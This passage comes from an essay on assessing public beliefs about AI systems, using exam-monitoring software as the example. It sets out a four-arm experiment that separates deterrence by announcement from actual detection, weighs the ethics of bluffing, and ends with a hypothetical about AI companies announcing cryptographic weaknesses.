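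She can check operators' behaviour as well as their stated beliefs by slipping cases with known answers, including some wrong flags, into their ordinary work and counting how many wrong flags they accept. An invigilator who accepts wrong flags because he thinks 90% of flags are correct needs better information. If he knows that only 40% are correct and accepts them anyway, better information won't help, and the cause is more likely to be lack of time or pressure from his manager.

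Asking students how many cheats the software catches reminds them that it exists and might change how they behave in the exam. The assessor can keep this from skewing the behavioural comparison by asking only a random sample of students and leaving their exams out of it.

### Four groups

Beliefs matter here because people act on them, and an experiment can measure those actions. It needs four groups, or "arms", one for each combination of whether the university announces the software and whether the software runs. Suppose the university assigns 500 students to each arm, and the following shares of them cheat.

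| | Software off | Software running |
|---|---|---|
| Not announced | 20% | 19% |
| Announced | 12% | 11% |

The announcement reduces cheating by 8 points when the software is off (from 20% to 12%) and by 8 points when it is running (from 19% to 11%). Running the software reduces cheating by 1 point with or without an announcement. Averaging each pair gives

$$\text{belief effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(20-12)+(19-11)\right] = 8 \text{ points},$$

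$$\text{function effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(20-19)+(12-11)\right] = 1 \text{ point}.$$

A university that installed the software and announced it would see cheating fall from 20% to 11%, and would probably credit the software with all 9 percentage points. The other two arms show that a notice alone would have produced 8 of them.

The effects of the software and the announcement may not simply add up. If cheating fell to 5% in the arm with both, the software would reduce cheating by 7 percentage points when announced but only 1 when not, perhaps because students who saw warnings on their screens took the announcement more seriously. An average of the two reductions would describe neither situation, so the university should report them separately.

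The function effect also differs from the detection rate. Software that nobody knows about can't deter anyone until it catches somebody and the news spreads, so it could catch every cheat and still have a function effect near zero in a first exam. The university therefore needs the ordinary accuracy test as well as the experiment.

The 8 points may not all come from belief in the software. An announcement also reminds students that cheating is against the rules and that somebody cares about it, and under Penney's conformity theory such a reminder may be enough on its own. A fifth arm, in which students read a reminder that doesn't mention software, would show how much of the effect depends on mentioning it.

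To compare the arms, the university has to measure cheating the same way in all of them. It can't use the software's flags, because the software is off in half of the arms. It could put a decoy page online with a distinctive wrong answer to one of the questions and count the students who copy it. This would miss other ways of cheating, so if the announcement made students switch from the web to their phones, the drop in copying would look like deterrence. Short oral exams for a random sample would catch some of those students.

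With 500 students in each arm, the margin of error on each effect is about 3 points. The belief effect is therefore clear, but the function effect could be zero. Detecting a 1-point effect reliably would take about 10,000 students per arm, which only a group of universities or the vendor could manage. Students who sit an exam together also talk to each other, so it is safer to assign whole exams to each arm than individual students. With 50 students per exam and 2% of the variation in cheating between exams, this widens the margin to about 4.5 points.

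The same experiment can measure whether the announcement deters a lawful act. Suppose students may use a chat window to ask an invigilator about an unclear question. Whether or not the software is running, 40% do so in the two arms without an announcement and 31% in the two arms with one. For every 1,000 students, the announcement stops 80 from cheating and 90 from asking a question they were entitled to ask. A university that measured only cheating would miss the second effect. Whether the announcement is worthwhile depends on how much those questions mattered, which the university can roughly estimate by comparing honest students' marks across the arms on the questions that most often needed explaining.

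The 9-point drop occurs even when the software is off, so improving the software would reduce it only if the improvement changed what students believed.

### Whether publishing error rates corrects beliefs

Vendors and regulators often suggest publishing error rates to correct false beliefs. The university can test whether this works by having half of the students in the announced arms read only the announcement. The other half also read that the software flags 2 honest students in 100, and must answer a question about that figure correctly before continuing. In Kloft and colleagues' experiments, a warning about a sham AI had more effect on people who had to pass such a check.

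The university then checks whether estimates move from 8 towards 2, and whether students start asking questions again. If the estimates move and the share who ask rises from 31% to 37%, fear of false alarms explains 6 of the missing 9 points. The other 3 come from students who don't want a machine watching them, however accurate it is. If the estimates move but the share stays at 31%, all of the harm comes from students not wanting to be watched, and the university can reduce it only by watching less or by changing what happens to people the software flags. If the estimates don't move, the notice has failed and the result doesn't show why fewer students ask questions.

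Experiments give mixed evidence that disclosing a system's accuracy helps. People who knew an AI adviser's record followed bad advice less often, but they still sometimes followed it. Telling students that a sham polygraph was 75% accurate instead of nearly perfect made little clear difference to what they disclosed. A published figure has to be well below people's expectations before it changes much, and even then some people ignore it.

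The figure must also reflect the conditions in which people will encounter the system. A false alarm rate measured in a quiet laboratory would mislead students who take their exams in shared flats and leave them with a false belief more precise than their old one.

### Ethics, rumour and useful bluffs

Two of the four arms are ethically awkward. In one, the university falsely tells students that software is running, and in the other it records them without telling them. European data protection law would normally forbid the secret recording, because it requires organisations to tell people when they collect their data.

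The university can drop the secret arm and lose little. The other three still give the belief effect (20% to 12%) and the function effect among students who know about the software (12% to 11%), the only group a lawful system would ever have. It can also avoid lying by telling some students that no software is running in their exam and the rest that a coin toss decides whether it is. Students in the second group face the same uncertainty whether the software is on or off, so comparing those who have it on with those who have it off isolates what the software does. However, the coin toss weakens the belief, because a student who thinks the software catches 60% of cheats would put her risk at 30%. The experiment would therefore probably understate the effect of announcing outright that the software is running.

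The university can get some evidence without an experiment. If monitoring software fails during an exam and students don't know, that exam serves as an arm in which monitoring is announced but the software is off. The university should interpret the results with care, because crashes may be more common in large exams or on old computers.

An assessor can measure a false belief without blaming the vendor for it. Developers will object that they can't control rumours, even when they describe their software modestly. The AI Act accepts part of this argument, since it limits a provider's risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate technical information. Recording where each belief comes from lets the assessor assign responsibility. The vendor is responsible for a figure from its sales presentation, and the government is responsible for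 an official's announcement that "EVERYONE should be on notice". When a rumour has no clear source, the organisation that installs the system is in the best position to respond. It can predict that a box labelled "AI emotion detection" will start rumours, and it can talk to the people affected or decide not to install the system.

The deterrence objection is harder to answer. If the university publishes that the software catches 10% of cheats, cheating may return to nearly 20%, which would harm honest students. One compromise is to tell students that the software flags 2 in 100 honest students, and to give both this rate and the detection rate to invigilators, buyers and outside auditors. Honest students need to know how often the software flags people like them, while the detection rate matters mostly to students who are thinking of cheating. If the questions return and cheating stays low,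 most of the benefit remains.

As with the polygraph, the compromise depends on one group keeping a secret from another, and some invigilators are students. It also leaves the university relying on a belief it knows is false, which becomes harder to defend as the penalty for cheating increases. The bluff may be tolerable for a weekly quiz, but for a final exam the university would do better to measure how much cheating the bluff deters and spend the money on something that catches cheaters.

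### Correcting too far

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, argued in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021) that researchers who wanted to counter hype often described AI systems as weaker than they were. They would cite old failures as if they applied to new models. In a well-known 2017 experiment, adding a distracting sentence to a passage made reading programs give wrong answers. Researchers went on citing this as a fact about language software in general, although later models were much less affected by such sentences. Bowman thought that these claims would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms, such as biased software for screening CVs, and would leave people less prepared for more powerful systems.

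The risk is greater for a risk assessment than for a research paper, because an organisation may leave an assessment unchanged for years. If the university's software improves from catching 10% of cheats to catching 60%, a notice that still gives the figure as 10% becomes underclaiming. A student who believes it and cheats may be penalised, when an accurate notice might have deterred her. An invigilator who learned that most flags are wrong may dismiss a correct one. Both would be type (C) harms caused by the attempt to prevent type (B) harm.

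It helps to give every published figure a date and a version number, and to withdraw it when the software changes. General statements such as "AI can't detect lies" are harder to keep up to date than "this version detected 67% of lies in this test", because nobody knows when the general ones stop being true. The table of beliefs also has to show where people underrate a system as prominently as where they overrate it. Assessors can't assume that the public overrates AI, since people may overrate an exam monitor and underrate a chatbot in the same week.

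Bowman's argument doesn't support giving vendors the benefit of the doubt. A seller who has no test results has no basis for a number, and an assessor can accurately say that the system is untested without claiming anything about its ability.

### Announcements that create belief

People who announce a capability sometimes have good reasons to withhold the evidence. Suppose two AI companies announce that their unreleased models have found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't name the algorithms, and they withhold their methods because criminals could copy them. They add that the public faces no immediate threat.

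Suppose also that the price of Bitcoin then falls sharply, and that a newspaper reports that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The report wouldn't show that investors had panicked over a capability that doesn't exist, because Bitcoin protects its owners' coins with a different kind of mathematics, based on elliptic curves. The sellers would have judged correctly if the weaknesses affected elliptic curves. Otherwise, people who sold at the bottom would have lost money by believing more than the facts supported, which is type (B) harm. Only people who knew the details could tell which had happened, and other news could have moved the price on the same day.

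Outsiders might get some evidence besides the companies' word. A government agency that had seen the findings could confirm them, or the companies could hurry to replace the cryptography in their own systems. Because replacing it is expensive, that step would be more convincing than a statement from companies that benefit when people think their models are powerful.

The four-arm design would not work here, because researchers could not randomly keep people from hearing such news. The first part of the method would still work. The companies would know which algorithms the weaknesses affect, so they could ask a sample of bankers, security staff and investors which ones they believe are broken, and privately compare the answers with the truth. If most people worried about safe algorithms, the companies could publish a list of those algorithms. But each algorithm on the list would narrow an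 attacker's search for the weak ones.
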